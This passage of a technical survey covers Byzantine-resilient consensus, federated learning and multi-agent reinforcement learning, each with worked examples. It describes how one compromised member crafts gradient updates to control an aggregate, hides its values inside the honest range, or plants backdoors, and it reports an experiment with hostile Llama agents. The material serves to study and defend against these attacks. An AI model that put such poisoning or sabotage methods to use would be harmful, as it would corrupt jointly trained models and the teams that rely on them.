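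A false value can pass the filter if it lies within the honest range. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, show that any such value lies between two honest values available to the member applying the filter, so it has the same effect as some weighted average of those two. A compromised member can therefore change how much weight honest values receive, but it can't introduce a value outside their range.

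### Why many neighbours are not enough

Staying in range doesn't ensure that the honest members agree. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a well-connected network in which they don't. Its eight-member version has two groups of four. Each member is linked to the other three in its own group and to exactly one member of the other group. An attacker would have to remove four members to cut the network in two, which is more than the three that classical theory requires for tolerating one liar.

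If everyone in one group starts at 10 and everyone in the other at 20, each member hears three values equal to its own and one that differs. With f = 1, it discards the different value, so no estimate ever changes, even though all eight members are honest. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes a similar failure among robots, which may have so few neighbours that they discard everything they hear.

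Classical methods can handle such networks by sending messages along several separate routes, but this usually requires members to know the whole network. If members know only their neighbours, the network needs a stronger property, which LeBlanc and colleagues call r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. The network of eight is only 1-robust, since no member of either group has more than one outside neighbour. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the stronger requirement as a trade-off for an algorithm that is practical to compute.

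We can see why this property leads to agreement by putting the members with the highest values in one group and those with the lowest in another. If an honest member of either group has at least f + 1 neighbours outside it whose values lie further towards the middle, it can discard at most f of them, so at least one remains and the member's own value moves inward. This repeats until one of the groups has no honest members left, which means the range of honest values has shrunk.

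### Broadcasting and equivocation

The exact condition depends on whether a compromised member must send everyone the same value or can equivocate. LeBlanc and colleagues give these conditions for W-MSR on a fixed network:

| Limit on compromised members | What they can send | Condition for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| At most f in the network | One value to everyone | The network must be (f+1, f+1)-robust, and this is enough |
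| At most f among any honest member's neighbours | One value to everyone | (2f+1)-robust is enough; (f+1)-robust is necessary |
| Either of these limits | Different values to different members | The honest members alone must form an (f+1)-robust network, and this is enough |

For f = 1, the condition in the first row is (2,2)-robustness. It means that for any two groups with no members in common, either every member of one group has at least two neighbours outside that group, or at least two members across both groups each have at least two neighbours outside their own group. If one of those two is compromised, the other can still carry information between the groups.

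The ring with E at its centre is (2,2)-robust, so E can't prevent agreement if it has to send every member the same value, but it can if it sends them different values. If A and B hold 10 and C and D hold 20, E can tell A and B "10" and C and D "20". Each honest member then hears one value that differs from its own and discards it, so no estimate changes. Without E, the ring is only 1-robust, which doesn't meet the condition in the last row. If E had to send everyone 10, C would hear 10 from both B and E, could discard only one of them, and would lower its estimate.

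These conditions mean that a fully connected team of three can withstand one broadcasting liar, but a team needs at least four members to withstand an equivocating one. This minimum of four matches the 3f + 1 bound.

A designer doesn't know which members will be compromised, so the safest target is a (2f+1)-robust network, which satisfies every condition in the table. For one compromised member, the target is a 3-robust network. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) notes that a network of n members has a robustness of at most n/2, rounded up, and that a fully connected network reaches this limit. A 3-robust network therefore needs at least five members.

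Zhang and colleagues proved that checking whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of two or more, so no known method is fast for every large network. Building a robust network is much easier. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that a network stays 3-robust if it starts with five fully connected members and each newcomer links to any three existing ones. A network of 100 members built this way has 295 of the 4,950 possible links. Zhang and colleagues also found that large random networks generally become r-robust and r-connected at the same density of links, so the difference between the two properties matters most in networks with a deliberate structure, such as separate departments with few contacts between them.

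### When members share a cost to minimise

Often a team needs the best value, not just a common one. In distributed optimisation, each member has its own cost function, which gives the cost of every possible value x from that member's point of view, and the team looks for the x with the lowest average cost. The usual method adds a step to the averaging:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t) − α_t · d_i(t),

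where d_i(t) is the slope of member i's own cost function and α_t is a step size that shrinks over time. Each member averages with its neighbours, then moves a little in the direction that lowers its own cost. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that one immovable member captures this method too. As the steps shrink towards zero, the members' own costs lose their pull and only the averaging remains.

Their remedy is to apply the trimming filter before averaging. They assume the cost functions are convex (bowl-shaped) with limited slopes, and the step sizes shrink to zero slowly enough for their sum to be infinite. If the network is (f+1, f+1)-robust when compromised members broadcast, or (2f+1)-robust when they equivocate, the honest members' estimates draw ever closer together and end up within the range of the values each would have chosen alone.

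This is weaker than finding the optimum, and Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that no method can offer both. In a team of four, for example, suppose each member's cost is the squared distance from x to its own target, so the best x is the mean of the targets. Three members have targets of 10, 12 and 14. The fourth behaves exactly as an honest member with a target of 44 would, which moves the optimum to 20. The others cannot detect the lie, because 44 could have been its real target. A method that always finds the optimum for honest teams must therefore also answer 20 here, and the fourth member could have obtained any other answer by faking a different target.

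A resilient method, however, sometimes ignores honest members. Sundaram and Gharesifard give an example in which each neighbourhood can contain at most one liar (f = 1). Three quarters of the members have a target of 0 and all hear one another. Each of the remaining members has links to three of this majority, and no two minority members share a contact, so each majority member hears only one minority member. Suppose the minority honestly has a target of 8, which makes the true optimum 2. The whole minority could be lying without breaking the limit on liars, and then 0 would be the only answer within the honest range. The majority can't distinguish the two cases, so any method that guarantees an answer within the honest range must answer 0 in both.

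In a fully connected team, where f = 1 allows only one compromised member, the same argument gives a smaller error. If one honest member of a team of n has a different target from the rest, it should move the result by 1/n of the distance to that target, but a resilient method may have to ignore it. The same trade-off arises when machines train a model together and trim one another's updates.

### Trimming proposals from language models

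Anand and Pappas gave a trimming filter of this kind to 15 honest Llama-3.2-3B agents. In the main experiment, these agents and a varying number of hostile ones, all connected to one another, proposed whole numbers between 0 and 50 after seeing only the previous round's proposals. The filter removed the f highest and f lowest proposals before an honest agent read the rest. The model then proposed whatever number it chose instead of computing an average. The proof that honest values stay in range doesn't apply here, because a language model can ignore the numbers in its prompt.

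The filter nevertheless greatly increased agreement among the honest agents. With two hostile agents and a temperature of 0.5 (temperature controls how random a model's output is), the honest agents agreed in 10 per cent of ten trials without the filter and 100 per cent with it. At a temperature of 0.7, agreement rose from 0 to 100 per cent with two hostile agents and from 0 to 90 per cent with four.

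The unfiltered figures are very noisy. In other batches of ten trials with two hostile agents, run at various temperatures and numbers of rounds, Anand and Pappas recorded unfiltered agreement anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. The filtered results hardly varied, so the evidence that trimming helped is much stronger than any estimate of how much it helped.

Anand and Pappas also tested what happens when the defender overestimates the threat. They set f to six when there were zero, two or four hostile agents. The honest agents agreed in every trial, even though the filter left them only a handful of proposals to read. With no hostile agents, agreement rose from 60 to 100 per cent, so the filter evidently also reduced the honest agents' own confusion. Discarding so many honest proposals did no harm here because any number was acceptable and every agent heard every other. On the network of two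 groups of four, by contrast, setting f to one when there are no hostile agents prevents agreement.

The filter helped little on a network that was not fully connected. Anand and Pappas checked every relevant division of this network and confirmed that it met the theoretical condition for up to four hostile agents. Within that limit, the honest agents already agreed in most trials without a filter. Anand and Pappas suggest that trimming helps less where the network already provides robustness. That can't be the full explanation, because unfiltered agents often failed on a fully connected network, which is the most robust kind. The number of proposals each agent had to read may also have mattered, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the network's robustness.

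In the fully connected team, the filter kept working even with more hostile agents than the 3f + 1 bound allows. Anand and Pappas attribute this to their adversaries making extreme proposals, which trimming is designed to remove.

### Hiding inside the honest range

In the ring with E at its centre, E can still control the team's estimate by avoiding extreme values. If E reports 13 in every round, A and B rise towards 13, C and D fall towards it, and all four converge on 13. C had the same control over A and B under plain averaging, but E's choice of value is now limited. LeBlanc and colleagues point out the same weakness in a simulation with 14 members whose values lay between 0 and 1. With plain averaging, the compromised member, which had the most connections, dragged the others out of that range. W-MSR prevented this, but the compromised member could still have steered the group to a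 value of its choice between 0 and 1 by holding that value from the start.

A compromised member that stays within the range of honest estimates can do more harm when that range is wide. If the honest members' initial temperature readings run from 19.8 to 20.4 degrees, it can do almost no harm. If their initial estimates of a repair bill run from £1,000 to £50,000, it may largely determine the team's final estimate.

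In distributed optimisation, a hidden compromised member can also keep the team from ever settling. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe a fully connected team of five in which three honest members have a target of 0, a fourth honest member has a target of 9 and the fifth is compromised. At first the fifth copies the majority, so the three discard the fourth's value as extreme and everyone drifts towards 0. Once they are close, the fifth reports a number higher than the fourth's. The three now discard the fifth's value instead and take the fourth's into account, so everyone drifts upward. By switching back and forth, the compromised member keeps the honest members moving between two values for ever, although they agree with one another and stay within the honest range.

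Keeping an estimate within the range of honest answers is also a poor safeguard when an answer is either right or wrong. If some honest agents answer 12 to a mathematics problem and others answer 15, then 13 is within the range, but no honest agent gave that answer. For such problems, Lee and colleagues still use trimming, but each agent discards the answers it scores lowest rather than the highest and lowest numbers.

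## How does a jointly trained model survive one poisoned contributor?

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners, called clients, which may be hospitals, banks or phones. In each round, a central server sends every client the current model, and each client sends back an update, which is a change to the model's parameters computed from its own data. The server combines the updates, adjusts the model and starts the next round. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, describe the method as well suited to healthcare and finance, where rules often forbid institutions to share records. But because the server never sees the data behind an update, it can't check directly whether a client computed it honestly.

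If each update is a gradient, the server changes the model by the formula

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − γ · F(g_1, …, g_n),

where θ(t) is the list of parameters in round t, g_i is client i's gradient, γ sets the size of the step and F is the aggregation rule. The server is a hub, and most of this research assumes that it is honest.

### One client controls any average

The usual choice for F is an average, sometimes weighted by how much data each client has. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no such rule withstands even one compromised client. Let

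F = λ_1·g_1 + … + λ_n·g_n,

where none of the weights λ_i is zero. If client n wants the result to be some vector U, it sends

g_n = (U − λ_1·g_1 − … − λ_(n−1)·g_(n−1)) / λ_n.

When the server sums the updates, the honest terms cancel and the result, F, equals U. Since the client can choose any U, it can control the result in every round and keep the training from converging. Giving the client a small weight doesn't help, because it can send a correspondingly larger vector. The proof assumes the client knows the other updates. Without that knowledge, it can't set the result exactly, but it can still push the average as far as it likes.

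Suppose a model has one parameter and four honest clients send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 1.0. A fifth, malicious client can move the mean of all five updates to −19.2 by sending 5 × (−19.2) − 4.0 = −100. The server then steps in the wrong direction, about nineteen times as far as it should.

### Four rules that resist an outlier

Real updates have one coordinate for each parameter, and there may be billions. Two common replacements for the average treat each coordinate separately:

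- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values in every coordinate k: F_k = median(g_1k, …, g_nk).
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean applies the trimming filter that sensors use among neighbours to each coordinate: F_k = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2f).

Two others compare whole vectors:

- The geometric median is the vector v with the smallest total distance to all updates: F = argmin_v Σ_i ‖v − g_i‖.
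- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, gives each update a score, s(i) = Σ_j ‖g_i − g_j‖², where j runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to g_i. F is the update with the lowest score.

Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, so it needs at least five clients to withstand one compromised client. In the example, each client's score uses its two nearest updates:

| Client | Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
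|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −100 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 20,381.81 |

Clients 1 and 4 tie, and Krum picks the lower-numbered client, so its result is 1.0. The median is also 1.0, as is the geometric median, which is the same as the median for single numbers. The trimmed mean discards −100 and 1.1 and averages the other three values, which gives about 0.97.

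Krum compares each update only with its nearest neighbours because comparing it with all the others is unsafe. Blanchard and colleagues considered choosing the update closest to all the others, which works against one compromised client but not against two. One sends an enormous vector, which drags the centre of all the updates far away, and the other sends a vector at that new centre, so the rule selects it.

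Krum's guarantee also depends on how noisy the honest updates are. Clients usually estimate their gradients from small random samples of data. With ten clients and f = 1, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical error of an honest estimate to be less than about a fifth of the true gradient's length. Gradients shrink as a model approaches its best state, so this condition eventually fails unless the clients use larger samples.

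### Honest clients that look like outliers

All four rules estimate the middle of the updates. This makes sense if every client draws on the same kind of data, because honest updates then differ only by noise. But clients usually hold different data, and the model has to learn from those differences. Suppose three honest clients send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), moves the model partway in each client's direction. Their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing even without an attack.

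*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured this effect with 20 honest clients learning to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others. When the clients held different digits, averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, Krum 89.9, the geometric median 82.6 and the coordinate-wise median 80.4. Krum and the two medians had learned only the two or three most common digits.

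They also designed an attack that exploits the problem, in which compromised clients copy one honest client in every round. No filter can single out the copies, since they are identical to an honest update, but they give that client's data too much weight. With five copying clients out of 25, averaging reached 92.7 per cent, while Krum fell to 37.3. Later rules do better, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that a defence can do more harm than the attack.

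More recent results are consistent with this. Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *H+*, trained image classifiers while some clients sent random noise. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the coordinate-wise median reached 49.0 per cent accuracy with 20 per cent attackers and 48.6 per cent with 40 per cent attackers. When the clients' data differed more, accuracy fell by about half, to 22.8 and 24.0 per cent respectively, a much larger change than doubling the number of attackers caused.

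Zuo and colleagues then used the median only as a reference point and averaged the updates closest to it. This raised the two lower scores to 54.2 and 53.3 per cent, so most of the loss had come from discarding honest information. However, random noise is easy to filter out, so this comparison is weak evidence about attackers who imitate honest clients.

### Small lies that add up

A compromised client can also send updates that fall within the normal variation of honest ones. Near the best model, honest gradients average zero, so the four honest clients might send 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0. If the fifth sends −0.1, the trimmed mean is about −0.03, the same as if it had sent −100. A push this small does no harm in one round. But honest errors vary in direction and tend to cancel out over many rounds, while the fifth client can always push the same way. The model drifts until the honest gradients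 pull it back equally hard, and it stays there however long training lasts.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that a rule that ignores earlier rounds, as all four rules above do, can't avoid such a lasting error. The proof requires at least four compromised clients, and more for longer training, so it doesn't strictly cover the case of only one, although the example works the same way.

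The remedy is to give the clients a memory. Instead of its latest gradient, each client sends a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

m_i(t) = (1 − β) · g_i(t) + β · m_i(t−1).

With β = 0.9, the running average covers roughly the last ten rounds. If honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1, a compromised client that shifts its own by 1 doesn't stand out in any single round. In the running averages, the honest standard deviation falls to about 0.23, provided the noise is independent between rounds, so a constant shift of 1 is more than four standard deviations from the honest mean. The compromised client can still send any gradient, but it can't shift its gradients nearly as far without standing out.

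*Learning from History* combines momentum with a rule called centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result, v, and limits how far any client can pull away from it:

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ_i (m_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖).

The server counts deviations of up to τ in full and shortens longer ones to τ. With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.2, the update of −100 in the first example counts as a deviation of −0.2, and the result is 0.96. One client can pull the result by at most τ/n per round. An honest client with unusual data keeps some influence, whereas trimming might remove its update altogether. In the test with rare digits and no attackers, clipping matched plain averaging at 98.8 per cent.

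Even a shortened outlier pulls the result towards itself. Wang, Sheng and colleagues proved in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) that this bias grows with the share of compromised clients and with the differences between honest ones. Their rule ignores any update further than τ from the current estimate, which brings the result in the example back to 1.0. But it also ignores honest clients beyond τ, so the rule depends heavily on a good choice of τ.

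### Mixing updates before filtering them

Another approach is to make the honest updates more alike before applying a rule such as Krum or the median. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the updates into groups of s, averages each group and applies the rule to the averages. This cuts the variance between honest contributions by a factor of s. In the test with rare digits, groups of two raised accuracy with the median from 80.4 to 95.6 per cent.

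Bucketing also spreads the damage, because one compromised client corrupts its group's average. With ten clients in pairs, one bad update in ten becomes one bad average in five. Wang and colleagues point out that pairing can lower a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter if every compromised client lands in a different pair.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which doesn't rely on chance. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself. In the five-client example with f = 1, the four updates nearest to each honest update are the four honest ones, so each honest update becomes 1.0. The update of −100 becomes the average of −100, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which is about −24.3. The trimmed mean of the mixed values is exactly 1.0, compared with 0.97 before mixing.

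### An error that no rule can avoid

To compare rules, Allouah and colleagues measure how far the result can be from the honest average. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if, whatever f compromised clients send,

‖F − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · V,

where ḡ is the average of the honest updates and V is their mean squared distance from it. Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). For ten clients with one compromised, this limit is 1/8. Even the best possible rule may therefore miss the honest average by √(1/8), or about 35 per cent of the typical distance between an honest update and that average.

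Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, list the values of κ that researchers have proved for the common rules. With one compromised client, their formulas give:

| Rule | 10 clients | 10 clients, with mixing | 100 clients | 100 clients, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 1.64 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 5.06 | 5.39 | 4.08 | 0.41 |
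| Krum | 6.75 | 6.89 | 6.06 | 0.57 |
| Limit for any rule | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual errors may be much smaller. Mixing improves the guarantees for Krum and the medians about tenfold with 100 clients, but doesn't improve any of them with ten. The trimmed mean has the best guarantee in both cases without mixing.

A similar limit applies to the finished model. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some error remains however long training lasts, and that it is at least proportional to f/n and to the squared differences between honest clients' gradients. The error remains because, as in distributed optimisation, a false gradient can look exactly like one computed from rare but genuine data.

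Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned this into a formula with explicit constants. They describe the differences between honest clients with two numbers, G and B. The mean squared distance between the clients' gradients and their average is at most G² + B² times the squared length of that average. G thus covers differences that remain even at the best model, and B covers differences that grow as the model moves away from it. The lowest loss that any method can guarantee then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

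(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)·f) · G²,

where μ measures how steeply the loss curves around its minimum. For n = 10, f = 1 and B = 0, this comes to G²/(64μ).

A small example gives the same figure. Each of ten clients has a loss of μ/2 times the squared distance from its optimum. Nine report data with an optimum of 0, and the tenth reports data with an optimum of 9. If the tenth client is lying, the best value for the honest clients is 0. If one of the others is lying instead, eight honest clients have an optimum of 0 and one has an optimum of 9, so the best value for them is 1. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so its safest choice is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 either way. The excess loss is therefore μ/8, which equals G²/(64μ) because G² is 8μ² in the second case.

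When B is larger, one client can do more damage. If B² is 6, the minimum error for one compromised client in ten rises to G²/(16μ). If B² is 8, the denominator in the formula for that error is zero, and no method can guarantee a limit on the error. The breakdown point is therefore 1/(2 + B²) rather than the one half that earlier theory suggested. Allouah and colleagues ran tests in which each client held a single type of digit. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were compromised, even with mixing.

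Karimireddy and colleagues also found that a large enough model can avoid this limit. If the model can fit every client's data at once, all honest gradients are zero at the best model, so G is zero and the minimum error disappears as long as B is not too large. Honest updates also become more alike as training proceeds, which makes a malicious update easier to detect. A larger model doesn't help if the clients' data conflict, for example because two hospitals label identical scans differently.

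### Guessing how many clients are compromised

Krum, the trimmed mean and nearest-neighbour mixing all need a value for f, which the server can only guess. Chen, Zhang and Huang analysed what happens when the guess, f̂, is wrong. If the guess is too low, the damage can be unlimited. For example, with f̂ = 1 and updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, −100 and −100, the trimmed mean discards only one of the false values and returns −32.7.

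If the guess is too high, the damage stays limited, but the rule becomes less accurate. The lowest possible κ for a rule built to withstand f̂ compromised clients is f̂/(n − f − f̂), where f is the true number. For ten clients this gives:

| Assumed number (f̂) | Lowest κ if nobody is compromised | Lowest κ if one client is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unlimited |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
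| 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The middle column shows how much accuracy is lost to protection when nobody attacks. Preparing for one compromised client out of ten lowers accuracy almost as much when all ten are honest as when one is compromised. Preparing for four lowers it about six times as much as preparing for one. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the estimated number of compromised clients as close to the true number as possible without going below it. When in doubt, a server should guess high, since the harm from overestimating has a known limit.

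The table gives worst-case limits for one round of aggregation, which can't be converted into percentage points of test accuracy. The loss also depends on how much the honest updates differ, because κ multiplies their variance. Overestimating the number of poisoned contributors does no harm if the honest updates are identical, but otherwise it may discard the only updates learned from cases of a rare disease.

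Wang and colleagues report that their rule remains robust if the server always assumes that about half the clients are compromised. This would remove the need to guess how many are, but the limits in the table still apply. A rule that can withstand four compromised clients in ten has a κ of at least 0.67 even when there are none.

### Learning the weights

Most of the older rules either remove a client or count it equally with the others. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, treat the clients' weights as something to learn along with the model, in a method called FedLAW. Each round of training has two exchanges:

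1. The clients send their gradients, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model.
2. The clients report their losses and gradients on the trial model. The server raises the weights of clients whose updates helped to lower the overall loss, and then updates the real model.

No client's weight may exceed a fixed maximum, and only a fixed number of clients may have a weight above zero, so the server still needs an estimate of how many clients to exclude.

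Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. The tests covered five kinds of attack, with between 10 and 40 per cent of the clients malicious. They compared FedLAW with methods including Krum, both medians, the trimmed mean, centred clipping, bucketing and Bulyan, which combines Krum with coordinate-wise filtering. Each result is the average of five runs.

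FedLAW's advantage was largest when many clients were malicious. When 40 per cent of clients trained on false labels and the clients' data differed moderately, FedLAW reached 70.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2 per cent for Bulyan, the best of the older rules. When 40 per cent reversed their gradients and the data differed more, it reached 59.4 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for the next best rule, while the geometric median and clipping failed to converge. Against an attack that hides small deviations within the normal variation among honest clients' updates, FedLAW only matched the strongest older rules.

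These results are weaker evidence about a single compromised client, since even the mildest test had 20 malicious ones. The weights settled within about 20 rounds and hardly changed afterwards, so a client that behaved well until then might keep its influence when it began to attack. None of the five attacks was designed to wait this way. Parsa and colleagues acknowledge the extra exchange in each round, but argue that faster learning offsets most of it.

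Comparisons of aggregation rules depend on which attacks are used. González and colleagues tested a trimmed mean with clipping and mixing on ten honest clients and two malicious ones, with data that differed greatly between clients. It did well against one attack but worse against two others. Their software therefore runs every attack on a list and scores each rule by its worst result. But for each attack it uses the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, which overstates the performance of a rule whose model later deteriorates.

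### Hidden backdoors

The attacks described so far try to make the whole model worse. A backdoor makes the model fail only on certain inputs. For example, it can make the model assign any image that contains a particular mark to a category the attacker chose.

Average accuracy doesn't reveal a backdoor because ordinary test data contain few or none of the affected inputs. If one test image in 10,000 carries the mark, a backdoor that works every time lowers the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, far less than the normal variation between training runs. To measure how often the model fails on marked images, testers would first have to know or guess the mark.

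The guarantees above don't rule out backdoors either. They limit the distance between the server's result and the honest average, or the loss averaged over honest clients' data. A small change in the parameters may be enough to alter the model's behaviour on rare inputs, and honest clients without such inputs have no data that would correct it. Differences between clients make backdoor attacks easier, since an update that concerns rare inputs may also come from an honest client with rare data. Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors a challenging open problem and leave them out of their analysis. Parsa and colleagues include a backdoor among their five attacks, but their main measures are how well the server identifies malicious clients and average test accuracy, which can be high even if the backdoor succeeds.

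### When privacy hides the evidence

Keeping data on the client's own machine doesn't fully protect it, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from an update. Secure aggregation therefore encrypts the updates so that the server learns only their sum. But a sum is a linear combination, so one compromised client can make it equal anything, and the server can no longer inspect individual updates to identify the attacker. Robust rules have to compare the individual contributions that privacy methods have to hide, and *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes the two aims as fundamentally in tension.

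*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) describes a scheme that reveals to the server only what its aggregation rule needs. Each client splits its update into coded pieces and gives one to every other client. A small group of clients cannot reconstruct an update from the pieces it holds, but the clients can use the pieces to compute the distances between updates. The server learns these distances, which are enough for nearest-neighbour mixing and Krum. It also learns the final result and the distances between the mixed updates, but nothing else about the individual updates.

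With b compromised clients and up to z clients pooling what they know to spy on the others, the scheme needs more than 3b clients and more than 2(z + b). If b and z are both 1, it needs at least five clients. Its main drawback is that the amount each client must send grows with the square of the number of clients. Egger and Bitar reduce this amount by having clients send a much shorter estimate of the gradient. They also assume that the server doesn't collude with any client.

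GISKARD computes an approximate coordinate-wise median without a central server. For each parameter, the protocol picks a number and counts the clients whose value is at or below it. In the first example, only one of the five values is 0 or less, so the median must be above 0. All five are 2 or less, so the median is at most 2, and further counts narrow the range. Each client answers only yes or no in each count, so a dishonest client can change a count by at most one. Small committees of clients count coded answers and add random noise, so the published counts reveal little about any one client.

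Touat and colleagues prove that the protocol works as long as fewer than a quarter of the participants are compromised. They tested it with up to a million participants, and the busiest participant sent almost a thousand times less data than in the closest competing system. Hiding one client's answer takes the same amount of noise in a group of ten as in a group of a million, so the noise distorts the counts far more in the small group. The method is therefore better suited to phones than to a handful of hospitals. The protocol also uses a coordinate-wise median, which tends to discard unusual honest data.

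## Can agents trained to cooperate cope when a teammate turns against them?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, where a team learns by trial and error to earn a shared reward, each agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen so far. If r_t is the team's reward at step t, training looks for the policies with the highest value of

J = E[r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …],

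where E is the average over many runs and γ, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less.

Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning program can use everything all the agents see and do. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own partial view and may not see what a teammate is doing, so it relies on that teammate to behave as it did in training. This makes a compromised member harder to contain than in federated learning, since a team can't discard a member's past actions the way a server can discard a suspicious update.

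### One captured fighter

The first demonstrations used StarCraft II, a video game in which two armies fight. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) trained a team of five units to beat five units run by the game. They used QMIX, a standard method in which each agent has a network that rates its possible actions. A second network, used only in training, combines these ratings into an estimate of the team's total reward. Lin and colleagues then took control of one unit and played 500 games with each kind of misbehaviour.

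| Behaviour of the captured unit | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Always the action its own network rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| A policy trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

The trained saboteur hid until its team was nearly beaten, then walked towards the enemy and was killed. Sometimes it lured teammates away.

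An attacker can also defeat the team without controlling the unit, by altering only what it observes. When Lin and colleagues did this in a second experiment, the team again lost every game. They first learned which action would hurt the team most, then computed a small change to the observation that would make the unit's network choose that action. Each observation had 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes added up to 8.3 on average.

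Most of this damage came from losing a good fighter, since having one unit act at random already cut the win rate to 3.4 per cent. Deliberate sabotage lowered the reward only a little further. The drop in win rate also overstates the damage, because in an even fight a moderate handicap can turn nearly every win into a defeat. Lin and colleagues did not test the four uncompromised units on their own, so their figures don't separate the loss of the fifth unit's help from the harm it did.

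A team with one fighter fewer than its opponent can still win if it has learned to fight at that size. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that ten marines with trained policies beat eleven marines controlled by the game in almost every game. But when the same tests attacked the actions of a QMIX team in a battle of eleven against eleven, the team won only sometimes.

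Attacks have continued to improve. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a new way of altering one unit's observations and tests it on the same kind of five-unit QMIX team. Over ten runs, the attack lowered the team's reward further than several earlier attacks, including one designed for cooperative teams. The target team had no defence, so the result doesn't show how a team trained to withstand attacks would perform.

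### Why practice with reliable partners makes a team fragile

A team that trains only with reliable members has no reason to learn what to do when one fails. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) describes a StarCraft team that could win just by attacking, as long as enough of its units worked normally. This easy strategy left little incentive to explore others during training, and it failed when some units broke down. In another game, when one unit began to act at random, a healthy teammate also stopped acting sensibly, apparently because it had never encountered such a situation.

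The remedy in that paper is to make units break down during training. This prepares a team for random faults, but a saboteur can pick the moment and the action that do the most harm.

### Training with an attacker in the team

Adversarial training therefore replaces a teammate with an attacker that is itself learning. For one compromised member in a team of n, the objective given in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) comes to

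max_π [ V(π) + (1/n) · Σ_i min_α V(π, α_i) ].

Here π denotes the honest agents' policies, and V(π) is the team's expected reward when everyone follows them. V(π, α_i) is the expected reward when an attacker with policy α takes over agent i. The attacker looks for the α that lowers this reward most (the "min"), and the team looks for the π that does best both with and without an attacker (the "max").

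Training a team against a strong attacker in every possible case takes a great deal of computation because there are so many cases. In a team of five, there are five ways to have exactly one compromised member and 31 ways to have at least one.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* describes two ways to prepare agents for a teammate that turns against them, each with a drawback. Some methods train each agent as if all its teammates were attackers at once, which makes the agents too cautious because they learn to expect no help. Other methods train the team against a varied set of attackers, one case at a time. Each attacker then gets too little practice to become dangerous, so the team may still lose to a strong one.

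### When a partner is worth the risk

Caution about a partner can reduce an agent's average reward. Suppose an agent can either rely on a partner, for a reward of 10 if the partner is honest and 0 if it is compromised, or act alone, for a certain reward of 4. If p is the probability that the partner is compromised, relying on it gives an average reward of 10·(1 − p), which is more than 4 when p is below 0.6.

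An agent that assumes the worst expects a reward of 0 if it relies on its partner and 4 if it acts alone, so it always acts alone. It does so even when the probability p that the partner is compromised is 0.01 and relying on the partner would yield an average reward of 9.9.

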